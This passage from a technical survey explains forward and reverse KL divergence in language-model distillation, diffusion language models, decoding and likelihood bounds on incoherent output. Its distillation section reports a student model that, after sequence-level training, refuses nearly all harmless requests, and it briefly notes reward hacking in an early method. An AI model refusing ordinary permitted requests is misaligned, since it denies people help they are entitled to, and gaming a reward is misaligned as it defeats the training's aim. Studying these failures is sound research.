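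*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that per-token reverse KL on the model's own prefixes has the same value as sequence-level reverse KL, but training on the two gives different results. Token-level training treats the sampled prefixes as fixed, so it improves the student's next-token predictions at each prefix but doesn't change earlier choices to avoid trouble later. The full gradient of sequence-level reverse KL does both. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the common one-token estimate is unbiased for the fixed-prefix quantity but generally biased for the sequence-level one, because it omits future terms. Including those terms makes training noisier. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a worst-case variance bound that grows with text length T as T⁴ for the sequence-level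 estimate and as T² for the token-level one.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, work out what the future terms do. At a prefix c, the sequence-level gradient is the same as the gradient of token-level reverse KL towards an altered teacher:

$$\tilde P(v \mid c) \;\propto\; P(v \mid c)\,\exp\!\big(-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P \text{ over everything that follows } c, v)\big)$$

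The altered teacher gives more weight to a token v if the student closely matches the teacher after v, however unlikely v is under the real teacher. Suppose a teacher refuses a harmless request 17.5% of the time and answers it otherwise. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student's reverse KL might be 1 nat after starting a refusal and 10 nats after starting an answer. The altered teacher then refuses more than 99.9% of the time.

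Strauss and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. After sequence-level training, the student refused nearly all of the harmless requests, while token-level training with either direction of KL moved its refusal rates towards the teacher's. The over-refusal also appeared with Gemma 3 models.

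Refusing does lower the sequence-level reverse KL of a student that can't continue an answer as the teacher would, so in that sense the gradient is correct. But the same preference for openings that are easy to match can mislead a student that is able to match the teacher. Strauss and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which the student has to take the correct branch L times in a row. After a wrong first branch, the teacher chooses at random, as the untrained student does everywhere, so the two agree perfectly there. A single sequence-level update makes the student take the wrong first branch almost every time, and recovery takes a number of updates at least exponential in L². Token-level training needs on the order of L ln L updates. The preference can also help when the opening that is easiest to match leads to a correct answer.

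MiniLLM, a 2023 method, was an early attempt to minimise sequence-level reverse KL for language models. Agarwal and colleagues note that it relied on several tricks to control high variance, reward hacking and a bias in output length. Its developers saw repetitive and very short outputs, which the analysis by Strauss and colleagues helps to explain. Two models tend to make similar predictions about how a repetition continues, so repetitive text adds little to the divergence, and text that ends early has no further tokens to add to it. Most later work uses token-level training.

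A paper can even misstate which KL direction it uses. Zucchet and Linderman found a 2026 paper on self-distillation that reports using reverse KL while its code uses forward KL.

### Quality and variety in distilled models

Agarwal and colleagues argued early on for on-policy distillation, using T5 models with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Training on the student's own outputs generally beat training on a fixed set of texts in summarisation, translation and arithmetic. Moving from forward towards reverse KL reduced variety in summaries from the smallest student and often improved their quality at a sampling temperature of 1. The differences in quality shrank at lower temperatures. The best direction depended on the task. Reverse KL did much better at instruction following, while forward KL did well on arithmetic.

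Distillation usually pairs forward KL with the teacher's texts and reverse KL with the student's, so comparing the two changes both the divergence and the source of the prefixes. Piskorz and colleagues tested all four combinations. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with two learning rates. The best average accuracy was similar for both sources of prefixes, at 72% with the student's texts and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL reached 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

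The gradient formulas in the previous section help explain why reverse KL is much less stable. The forward gradient for a token's score can't exceed 1 in size. The reverse gradient can be enormous when the student gives high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none, and it nearly vanishes for tokens to which the student gives very little probability. Reverse KL therefore depends heavily on which prefixes appear in training. Forward KL succeeded even when the student went through a phase of writing largely incoherent, high-entropy text. In a number puzzle called Countdown, both directions gave similar accuracy on one attempt when the student trained on its own texts at the lower learning rate, but the student trained with forward KL solved clearly more puzzles within ten attempts.

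Training on the student's own texts did raise accuracy by 10 to 15% under both KL directions on a harder version of the puzzle that the students had not trained on. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained on their own texts with reverse KL unexpectedly kept writing mostly in English, while students trained with the other three combinations switched almost entirely to Spanish. A likely reason is that the teacher still gives English continuations a fair probability after an English prefix, and reverse KL doesn't require the student to cover the Spanish ones too.

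Which direction works better seems to depend on whether the student already has the skill. Strauss and colleagues trained a student of 1.5 billion parameters to use 96 functions from Python libraries released after the student. All runs used token-level training on the student's own texts. With forward KL, the student soon named the right function about as often as its teacher, but with reverse KL it learned far more slowly. Raising a token's probability from an initial value q₀ to nearly the teacher's level takes on the order of ln(1/q₀) updates with forward KL. With reverse KL, the number of updates grows at least as fast as a power of 1/q₀, apart from a logarithmic factor. An equal mixture of the two losses was about as fast as forward KL.

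On competition mathematics, where students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters already solved 13% and 23% of the problems, reverse KL matched or outperformed forward KL with every teacher. Its advantage grew as the teacher grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Forward KL pushed students towards words to which the large teacher gave high probability but they had given low probability, which may have led them to copy steps that they couldn't carry out reliably. Piskorz and colleagues saw a hint of the same pattern on longer mathematical solutions, where reverse KL on the student's own texts scored highest, but they ran each combination only once.

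In the Qwen3 runs by Zucchet and Linderman described earlier, training on the student's own texts slightly raised its entropy, so the loss of variety often associated with on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL, which is usually used with it. The loss compounds in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that sees extra hints or feedback. The hints already narrow the teacher's predictions. Reverse KL makes the student's predictions narrower still, and the next teacher is a copy of that student. In Zucchet and Linderman's runs on chemistry questions with a 7-billion-parameter model, this cycle made the entropy collapse, while an equal mix of forward and reverse KL kept it stable.

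### Forgetting old skills

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, which corresponds to reverse KL, matched or nearly matched the gains from fine-tuning on the new task and lost much less on other tasks. The paper also uses a simulation with bell curves, which quantifies the contrast between one-peak and two-peak models from the previous section. With one peak, the model forgot slightly more under reverse KL, as its overlap with the curve for old knowledge fell by 0.70, compared with 0.64 under forward KL. With two peaks, the overlap still fell by 0.12 under forward KL, but very little under reverse KL.

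They attribute the advantage to training on the model's own texts. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, and fine-tuning on answers the model regenerated in each pass over the data reduced forgetting substantially. Piskorz and colleagues found no such benefit in distillation. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points in every combination, and at the higher rate they fell by 11 to 14 points.

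The two results conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but their fine-tuned models then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training. The distilled students avoided this trade-off under forward KL. They learned from the teacher's full distribution at every token, which gives far more information than one sampled answer and may allow smaller updates. On this evidence, training on its own texts helps a model keep old skills when it learns from sampled answers, but there is little sign that distillation needs such texts.

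Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, offer another explanation of why reverse KL might preserve old skills, and one that also predicts failures. They consider a student that minimises its average divergence from several teachers, and they count the student's starting model as one of them. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the optimal student is

$$Q_{\text{forward}}(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x) \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{reverse}}(x) \propto \prod_i P_i(x)^{w_i}$$

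Suppose a question has ten possible answers and two teachers count equally. The expert teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, while the other gives each answer 0.1. The forward student answers correctly 55% of the time and the reverse student 77%, because multiplying by a constant doesn't change the expert's relative probabilities. But under reverse KL, one very inaccurate teacher can nearly rule out a correct answer. If the second teacher instead gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly, the reverse student gets it right only 1% of the time, while the forward student still gets it right about half the time.

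### What truncation and temperature do

Decoding settings can change the two divergences in opposite directions, as the toy model from the first section shows. Sampling at temperature τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so temperatures below 1 favour likely tokens.

| Setting | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.18 | 0.43 |
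| Top-p, threshold 0.75 | infinite | 0.01 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Always the most likely token | infinite | 0.51 |

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) note in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* that truncated samplers have infinite forward KL, which makes ordinary perplexity useless for comparing them. They add that truncation keeps reverse KL finite, but they mean the divergence from the truncated sampler to the original language model. Reverse KL to real text can still be infinite if the sampler keeps even one token that makes the text impossible under the distribution of real text.

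Truncation usually removes more bad tokens than good ones from a flawed model, which lowers its reverse KL to real text. For a perfect model, truncation can only raise it. If top-p sampling kept exactly 90% of a perfect model's probability at every step, reverse KL would be ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, per token. Over 100 tokens the total would be 10.5 nats, slightly more than for the model that writes gibberish after 1% of its starts. Yet a real writer might produce any of the truncated model's texts. The model would only lack variety, because it could produce only about one in 38,000 real texts.

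Any temperature above zero leaves every text possible, so perplexity remains computable. The toy model spreads its probability too widely, so a moderate reduction in temperature lowers both divergences, but a larger one makes the distribution too narrow. Once a language model has finished training, however, slightly scaling its output scores doesn't change the loss, a fact Zucchet and Linderman use to prove that its entropy equals its loss. Changing the temperature scales the scores in this way, and the loss is convex in the scaling factor, so a temperature of 1 already gives the lowest forward KL on the training data. Lowering the temperature therefore can't improve perplexity on those data, even if it would make the samples read better and reduce reverse KL.

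A decoding method can still lower forward KL if it does more than rescale next-token probabilities. Ji and colleagues look for the distribution over whole texts that has the smallest reverse KL to the language model while matching human text on chosen averages, such as the amount of repetition. They prove that the exact solution has a lower forward KL to human text than the language model does, and that the reduction equals the solution's reverse KL to the language model. In practice, they approximate this solution by drawing several continuations from the model and choosing one at random, with weights that favour human-like scores on the chosen measures.

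## Forward and reverse KL in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model learns to predict hidden tokens in real text, so its training loss is a forward measure, like that of an autoregressive model. The loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of real text, but only for a sampler that fills in one token at a time in random order. In practice, samplers often fill in several tokens per step and select the order themselves. The perplexity reported in a paper can therefore describe a different output distribution from the one that produced the paper's sample texts. Reverse KL is mostly used later, when developers train a faster student model on its own output.

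### From masked tokens to forward KL

As before, t is the probability of masking each token. The standard loss weights the network's surprise at the masked tokens by 1/t, and its average bounds the model's surprise at the whole text x:

$$-\ln Q(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\text{masks}}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} -\ln q(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\Big]$$

The weight stops heavily masked texts from dominating the average merely because they have more masked tokens.

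Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, describe the same bound without masks. Put the L positions in a random order σ, reveal the real tokens in that order, and add up the network's surprise at each one. The average over all orders equals the weighted loss. Each order also defines a generator of its own, Q_σ, which fills in one token at a time in that order. Its average surprise at real text is H(P) + KL(P‖Q_σ), so

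$$\text{average bound} = H(P) + \frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\sigma}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\sigma)$$

If a sampler picks its order at random, its output distribution is the average of all the Q_σ. The forward KL of an average is never more than the average of the forward KLs, so the loss is an upper bound. The two are equal only if the network gives each text the same probability in every order, as a perfect network would. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) instead derives the objective as a sum of KL divergences between the true and modelled denoising steps, with the true step as the first argument.

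Image diffusion models use Gaussian noise instead of masks. The network estimates the score, which is the slope of the log-density of noisy images. Wang and colleagues show that the forward KL between the true and modelled denoising paths equals a weighted average of the squared error in this estimate, up to a constant. The forward KL between finished images is never larger than the KL between paths, so this average also bounds it from above, up to the same constant.

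Developers often drop the weights from the loss. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found that masked models use training compute about 12% more efficiently without the factor 1/t. The same ideal predictions minimize both losses, but the unweighted loss no longer bounds the model's negative log-likelihood.

### Reported perplexity and the sampler in use

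Large open models such as LLaDA usually fill in the positions where the network is most confident, rather than choosing positions at random, which makes their text worse. Peng, Bezemek and colleagues (2025), in *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training*, prove that for such a sampler the true negative log-probability of a real text can exceed the supposed upper bound. Their counterexample uses an imperfect network that gives the same text different probabilities in different orders.

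Filling in several tokens per step changes the output distribution further. The exact probability of a text, Q(x), is then usually infeasible to compute because it is a sum over all the ways the sampler could fill in that text. A sampler that writes 1,024 tokens in 128 steps and picks positions at random has about 10^2158 ways to produce each text, and each way requires its own passes through the network.

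Turok and colleagues avoid the sum for samplers that choose positions by a fixed rule, based only on the tokens already in place and the network's predictions from them. Under such a rule, only one sequence of steps can produce a given text. Their program follows that sequence for a real text. At each step it applies the rule to choose positions, adds the log-probabilities of the real tokens at those positions to a running total, and reveals those tokens. The final total is the text's exact log-probability, and computing it takes as many network passes as generating the text.

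They applied this to a 110-million-parameter model that writes in blocks of 16 tokens, using 1,000 held-out texts of 1,024 tokens. The table gives the exact perplexity under three rules.

| Positions filled first | 1,024 passes | 512 passes | 256 passes | 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 21.5 | 44.5 | 109.0 | 240.3 |
| Most confident | 22.0 | 34.7 | 67.2 | 165.5 |
| Largest gap between the top two tokens | 22.4 | 32.3 | 57.7 | 141.3 |
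| Usual bound, whatever the sampler | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |

At one token per pass, the bound is slightly higher than the true perplexity. At two, the bound is too low, and at eight the true perplexity is six to ten times the bound, even though the network's weights don't change. Under the rule in the third row, going from one token per pass to eight raises forward KL by 1.84 nats per token, or about 1,900 nats per text.

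Forward KL does respond to this kind of incoherence if someone computes it for the right sampler. Turok and colleagues also had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 compare samples generated under different rules with the same number of passes. In all 14 comparisons with a clear winner, the winning rule also had the lower exact perplexity, and coherence was the most common reason for the verdict. The perplexities don't exactly describe the compared samples, because those were generated with top-p truncation, which the perplexity calculation leaves out. The method also can't handle samplers that pick positions at random or put masks back over finished tokens.

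Diffusion models compare better with autoregressive models when perplexity is computed exactly. Earlier work estimated that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues reproduced that figure with the bound and got about 9 times with exact likelihoods. But the lower figure applies to a sampler that writes one token per pass from left to right, so it lacks the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

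Bounds from different families of diffusion models are not comparable, because each kind of corruption leads to a different bound with an unknown amount of slack. Sahoo and colleagues study Duo, which corrupts text by swapping in random tokens instead of masks, which lets its sampler revise tokens later. At 1.7 billion parameters, Duo had a worse validation perplexity than the masked and autoregressive models but solved more problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after fine-tuning. The bound is therefore a poor guide for choosing between families, though this result doesn't prove that Duo's bound is looser, since solving problems and predicting text are different skills.

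### Why the loss misses errors in joint sampling

The loss sums the negative log-probabilities of individual tokens, so it is lowest when the predicted distribution for each token is correct given the visible tokens. No term depends on which tokens the sampler later draws in the same step.

*Dependency Breaks Validity of Loss Functions in Masked Diffusion Models* (Chao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language that has only two texts, 0000 and 1111, each with probability one half. A perfect network predicts 50:50 for each digit when all four are masked, and predicts the rest with certainty once any digit is visible. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which equals the entropy of the language. A sampler that fills in one digit at a time writes only the two real texts. A sampler that fills in all four at once picks each digit independently, so 14 of its 16 equally likely outputs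 are not in the language. It produces each real text with probability 1/16, which gives a true negative log-likelihood of ln 16, or 2.77 nats, but the reported loss is still 0.69.

Tang and colleagues found the same problem at a larger scale when they gave several samplers exact predictions for artificial sequences of 1,024 tokens. Most samplers reproduced the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens only as the number of steps approached the sequence length. LLaDA's sampler didn't reproduce them even then, and its output became more repetitive with more steps.

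A likely reason is that a confidence rule can depend on tokens the sampler has already drawn. Suppose a sampler for the first section's toy language draws a candidate for both blanks, keeps the more probable one, and then fills in the other blank. It writes "rained it" only if it draws both "rained" for the first blank and "it" for the second, each with probability 0.01. The phrase therefore appears once in 10,000 texts instead of once in 100, even though the predictions are exact and the sampler keeps only one token per step.

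An obvious remedy is a network that predicts several tokens jointly. EDLM and MDM-Prime do this in different ways, but both are trained with the usual loss formula. Chao and colleagues, who include developers of both models, show that this formula is no longer a bound when tokens are predicted jointly.

In the four-digit language, the loss counts a quarter of the surprise at the fully masked text, and once one digit is visible, predicting the rest adds nothing. With separate predictions, the total surprise of the four digits is ln 16, and a quarter of that is ln 2, the correct surprise for the first digit. A joint predictor assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two possible texts, so the total surprise is only ln 2. The formula still takes a quarter of this, which gives 0.17 nats. That is too low, because no model can have an average surprise below the entropy of the language, which is 0.69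 nats.

The developers corrected the error by converting the joint predictions into single-token ones before computing the loss, which raised the reported perplexity bound for a 286-million-parameter version of MDM-Prime from 13.41 to 39.48. They also withdrew a follow-up preprint that had reported better scaling than autoregressive models. The faulty formula is still a sound training objective because it is a weighted forward KL between the true and predicted joint distributions of the hidden tokens. The corrected bound is valid, but it doesn't measure any benefit the model gets from predicting tokens jointly.

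### Distilling many steps into few

Developers also reduce the number of steps by distillation, which trains a student model to generate in a few passes what its teacher generates in hundreds. Many methods train the student on its own samples.

Le Van Kiem, Simsekli and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, start the student from Gaussian noise instead of masks. The noise can coordinate the tokens: one noise pattern could lead to 0000 and another to 1111, whereas a row of masks is always the same. The training program adds fresh noise to the student's output and compares the result with equally noisy real text. The objective averages a reverse KL over noise levels:

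$$\int_0^1 \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)\,dt$$

Here Q_t and P_t are the noisy versions of the student's distribution and the real distribution. The noise gives both a positive density everywhere, so text impossible under P doesn't make the divergence infinite. With suitable token embeddings, the objective is zero only if the student matches the data exactly. However, training uses the teacher in place of the data, so the student can learn the teacher's errors.

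With four passes, their student generated 1,024-token texts with a generative perplexity of 45.6. The best earlier diffusion method scored 90.2 at the same token entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses different tokens. A second variant reached 14.9 with 256 passes, but its entropy was 5.00 nats instead of 5.44. These entropies correspond to about 150 and 230 equally common tokens, so part of the apparent improvement may come from less varied wording.

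An objective isn't reverse KL just because training uses the student's samples. The table classifies some common objectives, mostly following Le Van Kiem and colleagues.

| What training compares | Examples | Relation to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Densities of noisy samples | Diff-Instruct, DMD | Reverse KL at each noise level |
| Scores of noisy samples | SiD, moment matching | A different divergence |
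| Losses of two models on the student's text | IDLM | At least the reverse KL |
| Predictions for each token | DiMO | Not a KL between whole texts |

*Accelerating Diffusion Language Models via Inverse Distillation* (Li, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) introduces IDLM, whose objective follows the form of reverse KL, a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The first term is the teacher's loss on the student's text, which stands in for the surprise under P. The second is the lowest loss that another diffusion model can reach on the same text, which stands in for H(Q). Li and colleagues prove that the difference is never below the reverse KL. For masked diffusion with the likelihood weights, the two are equal if the teacher is perfect. The guarantee also requires the second model to reach its optimum, but real training only comes close.

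Researchers disagree about which KL direction is best for methods that match predictions token by token. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) uses reverse KL because this loss keeps the student close to the main peaks of a sharper teacher. In *Latent Shadows* (2026), reverse KL made the loss explode and training failed. Forward KL was stable but gave a poor generative perplexity of 110.86 at 32 steps, so the method combines a KL loss with ordinary cross-entropy.

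### Lost modes

Distilled students, like the samplers for known densities described earlier, can lose modes because their own output doesn't show what is missing. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) attributes the low variety and oversaturated colours of video models distilled with DMD to this problem, and brings real data back into training. Noise helps a little, because heavily noised modes overlap and can pull the student towards modes it has lost, but this pull almost disappears at low noise levels.

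Reverse KL itself also penalizes the student only slightly for missing a small mode. If a distribution has 120 equally large, well-separated modes, dropping one raises reverse KL by just 0.008 nats.

Published results on text distillation show less obvious damage. IDLM used 4 to 64 times fewer steps than its teachers while roughly preserving their entropy and generative perplexity. But neither measure would necessarily reveal that a student had dropped a topic, because the student could write about fewer subjects with equally varied words.

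Samplers for a known density have no real data to learn from. The reweighting method of Wang and colleagues adds noise to the sampler's stored past samples and weights each noisy sample by the ratio of the target density to the density of the stored samples. Reweighting can increase the influence of a rare sample, but it can't add samples from regions that the stored samples, even with noise, never reach.

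Training image models on a reward also often makes their outputs less varied. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small diffusion model towards several rewarded clusters. Ordinary reward maximisation collapsed onto one cluster even with a KL penalty, while the paper's method covered all of them. On a large image model, the method raised diversity by an average of 9.1% over the best earlier methods.

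The paper links the collapse to reverse KL, but plain reward maximisation becomes equivalent to minimising reverse KL to a reward-based target only when an entropy term is added. The proof that TMPO covers every mode applies only to a forward KL within each group of sampled images, so a mode with no image in the group does not affect that KL. As with the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, the gain in variety could also come from the new target.

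### States that training never shows

Diffusion models have their own form of exposure bias. The network trains on real texts with random masks, but during generation it receives partial texts built by the sampler, which can differ from the training texts in both the pattern of masks and the words.

The masks alone can differ greatly between training and sampling. Many samplers generate blocks from left to right, so they always continue a complete prefix. If training masks 30% of tokens at random, the probability that a 100-token prefix stays fully unmasked is about 3 × 10^-16, according to a calculation in *Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Training also often shows the network tokens that come after the gap. *Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models* points out that these tokens make prediction easier than continuing a prompt with no later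 tokens available.

A perfect network would predict correctly under any pattern of masks, so this mismatch matters only because real networks have limited capacity and use some of it on patterns that never occur during generation. Peng and colleagues weighted the loss toward the positions a confidence-based sampler would choose next, and the share of programming problems their model solved within ten attempts rose from 31.1% to 38.4%.

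Wrong words are a harder problem. In the four-digit language, a sampler that fills in two digits at once produces a mixed pair, such as 0 and 1, half the time. No real text contains both, so training can't teach the network how to continue, and even the language's exact distribution doesn't define what should come next.

*Measuring and Reducing Train–Inference Mismatch in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Coquet, Pimentel et al., ICML 2026) measures how far generation drifts from training by comparing the partial texts from each at every noise level. The comparison uses small classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input. The better a classifier can distinguish training states from sampling states, the larger the mismatch, although it can detect only differences that those activations preserve.

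Scores from early in generation predicted the quality of the finished text, and using them to steer the sampler produced substantially better text for the same compute. With this steering, top-p truncation was sometimes unnecessary or even harmful, which suggests that part of its usual benefit comes from keeping the sampler near states like those the network was trained on.

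## How much incoherence a small forward KL allows

A generator can write a lot of nonsense and still have a low forward KL. If a fraction a of its texts could never occur in real writing, its forward KL is at least −ln(1−a), and can equal that value. A generator whose output is half nonsense can have a forward KL of only 0.69 nats, and one whose output is 99% nonsense can have 4.6 nats. In texts of a thousand tokens, either amount barely changes the perplexity.

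### Two definitions of incoherence

The sequence error rate of Feng and colleagues counts only impossible texts, while the looser measure of Zhang and colleagues counts every text whose probability under P is at most some small threshold ε:

$$\text{sequence error rate} = 1 - \sum_{x:\,P(x)>0} Q(x) \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence rate} = \Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[P(x)\le \varepsilon\big]$$

The looser definition suits prose better, but a fixed threshold stops working as texts get longer. Real text with a perplexity of 15 has a probability of about 15^−L at L tokens, which is below 10^−8 by seven tokens. With a threshold of 10^−8, almost all of a perfect generator's text longer than a phrase would count as incoherent.

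*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a general version of this. When a language model generates a long text, the average surprise per token under that model is almost certain to be close to the average entropy of the next-token distributions it sampled from. The proof requires only a lower limit on the non-zero token probabilities. Applied to P, the result means that practically every long real text has a tiny probability that shrinks exponentially with length.

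One repair is to let the threshold shrink with length too, for instance by flagging texts whose surprise averages more than 4 nats per token when real text averages 3. This catches gibberish but misses single fatal errors. Suppose the surprise of one token has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats. The total over 1,024 tokens then has a standard deviation of about 80 nats, by a formula that Mudireddy and colleagues derive. An error that real writers make once in 100 million times adds only about 18 nats, so a text with one such error looks no more improbable than many ordinary texts.

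Zhang and colleagues avoid the length problem by applying their threshold of 10^−8 to the probability of each short block given the text before it. In their test, each block has eight binary digits, and seven of them determine the eighth, a check digit. The target distribution breaks this rule with a small probability η, while a sampler that draws the digits independently breaks it in about half of its blocks, whatever η is. Under the paper's settings, every violation falls below the threshold when η is 10^−8, but none does when η is 10^−4, because even the least likely violation then has a probability of 1.3 × 10^−8. Raising η from 10^−8 to 10^−4 therefore lowers the sampler's incoherence rate from about 50% to zero, although the sampler breaks the rule just as often.

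Another option is to fix the share of real data that fails the test. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) defines the α-support as the smallest region that contains a share α of the real data, and measures how often generated samples fall inside it. With α = 0.99, real data fail 1% of the time, and with α = 1, the test is whether a sample lies in the support of the real distribution. For text, however, the smallest such region consists of the most probable texts, so a long passage with a single slip can still pass.

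The limit on incoherence doesn't depend on any of these choices. It holds for any set of texts we call bad, whether the test is a grammar, a calculator or a human reader's judgment, as long as real writers never or almost never produce them.

### The exact limit

Call the set of bad texts A, and suppose that P gives it probability zero and Q gives it probability a. Now discard the generator's bad texts and rescale the rest to add up to 1. This gives a cleaned-up generator, Q_good, and on every real text Q(x) is (1−a) times Q_good(x). Substituting this into the definition of forward KL gives

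$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = -\ln(1-a) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{good}})$$

The last term is never negative, so forward KL is at least −ln(1−a). It equals that value when the good part of the output matches real writing exactly. Solving for a gives the largest share of nonsense that a given forward KL allows:

$$a \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

A forward KL of 0.01 nats allows at most 1% nonsense, 0.1 nats allows 9.5%, and 1 nat allows 63%. Under Pinsker's inequality, the textbook bound, the probabilities that P and Q give to any event can differ by at most √(KL/2), which would allow 7% nonsense at 0.01 nats. The exact formula gives a tighter bound because it uses the fact that real writers never produce the nonsense texts.

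The formula gives an upper bound on the share of incoherent output. The actual share may be far lower, because every other fault of the generator also adds to forward KL, through the second term. With a forward KL of 0.69 nats, half of the output could be nonsense, or all of it could be sensible but with some topics too common and others too rare.

Almost the same limit holds if real writers produce the bad texts very occasionally. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use a standard result called the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. Here every text goes into one of two bins, bad or good. If P gives the bad bin probability δ, then

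$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \;\ge\; \delta \ln\frac{\delta}{a} + (1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-a}$$

With δ = 10^−8 and a = 0.5, the right-hand side differs from 0.69 by less than a millionth of a nat.

The argument first appeared in work on images. Theis and colleagues, who credit it to a 2015 paper by van den Oord and Dambre, mix a good image model p with a useless one q, such as white noise, to get 0.01p + 0.99q. The mixture produces noise 99% of the time, but it gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that p does, so its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than p's. The log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, even for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The mixture could therefore easily have a higher log-likelihood than another model whose samples look much better.

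Mixing can also improve the samples. If q reproduces training images, 99% of the mixture's samples look perfect, and its log-likelihood is again within 4.61 nats of p's, however bad p's own samples look. Theis and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood and the appearance of samples are "largely independent". This is true for models many nats away from the data, but not for models close to zero, since a model with a forward KL of 0.01 nats can't produce noise more than 1% of the time.

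### Averaging over tokens

Language-model scores are averages per token, which makes these amounts even smaller. Over 1,024 tokens, 4.6 nats is 0.0045 nats per token. If a perfect model has a perplexity of 20, a generator that writes nonsense 99% of the time can have a perplexity of 20.09.

In the noise mixture, most of the extra loss falls on the first token. If the noise consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a typical real token is about 2,500 times as probable under the good model as under the noise. After one real token, the mixture gives the good model a weight of about 96%, so its later predictions nearly match the good model's. A plot of loss by position would show a large excess at the first token, but the overall average hides it.

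Errors that can happen at any token can ruin most texts while barely raising perplexity. Suppose a model is perfect except that, at each token, it has a 0.001 probability of making an error that never occurs in real text and ruins the text it appears in. The share of 1,024-token texts without an error is 0.999^1024, or 36%, so 64% are ruined. Forward KL is 1.02 nats, and 64% is the largest share of nonsense the formula allows at that value. Perplexity rises only from 20 to 20.02.

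The table shows the largest possible share of nonsense for several levels of forward KL per token.

| Forward KL per token | Perplexity (perfect model: 20) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 20.0002 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 20.002 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 20.02 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 20.2 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To keep the share of nonsense texts fixed, the error per token must be inversely proportional to text length. Feng and colleagues prove a matching result for masked diffusion models trained on text from a hidden Markov model, a random process in which each token depends on an unseen state that changes from step to step. They show that these models can achieve a sequence error rate of at most δ on texts of length L if the error in each token prediction is of order δ/L and the sampler takes enough steps.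 By the exact formula, limiting nonsense to 1% of 1,024-token texts requires a forward KL of about 0.00001 nats per token.

Nobody could confirm such a figure for real writing, because calculating it from a perplexity of about 20 would require knowing the entropy of the text to about one part in 300,000.

A forward KL this small would also be hard to reach. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a family of autoregressive models with a single adjustable number. It proves that, for any method of fitting that number to n training texts of L tokens each, some data distribution within the family leaves a forward KL of at least L/(4n) with a probability of at least one quarter. Guaranteeing less than 0.01 nats at 1,024 tokens would therefore take more than 25,000 training texts, even for a model with just one parameter to learn.

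Guarantees about variety weaken with length for the same reason. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, study the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, or more generally their expected similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that the model's value differs from the target's by at most the square root of forward KL. Since the difference can never exceed 1, this bound gives no information once the whole answer's forward KL reaches 1 nat. An error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

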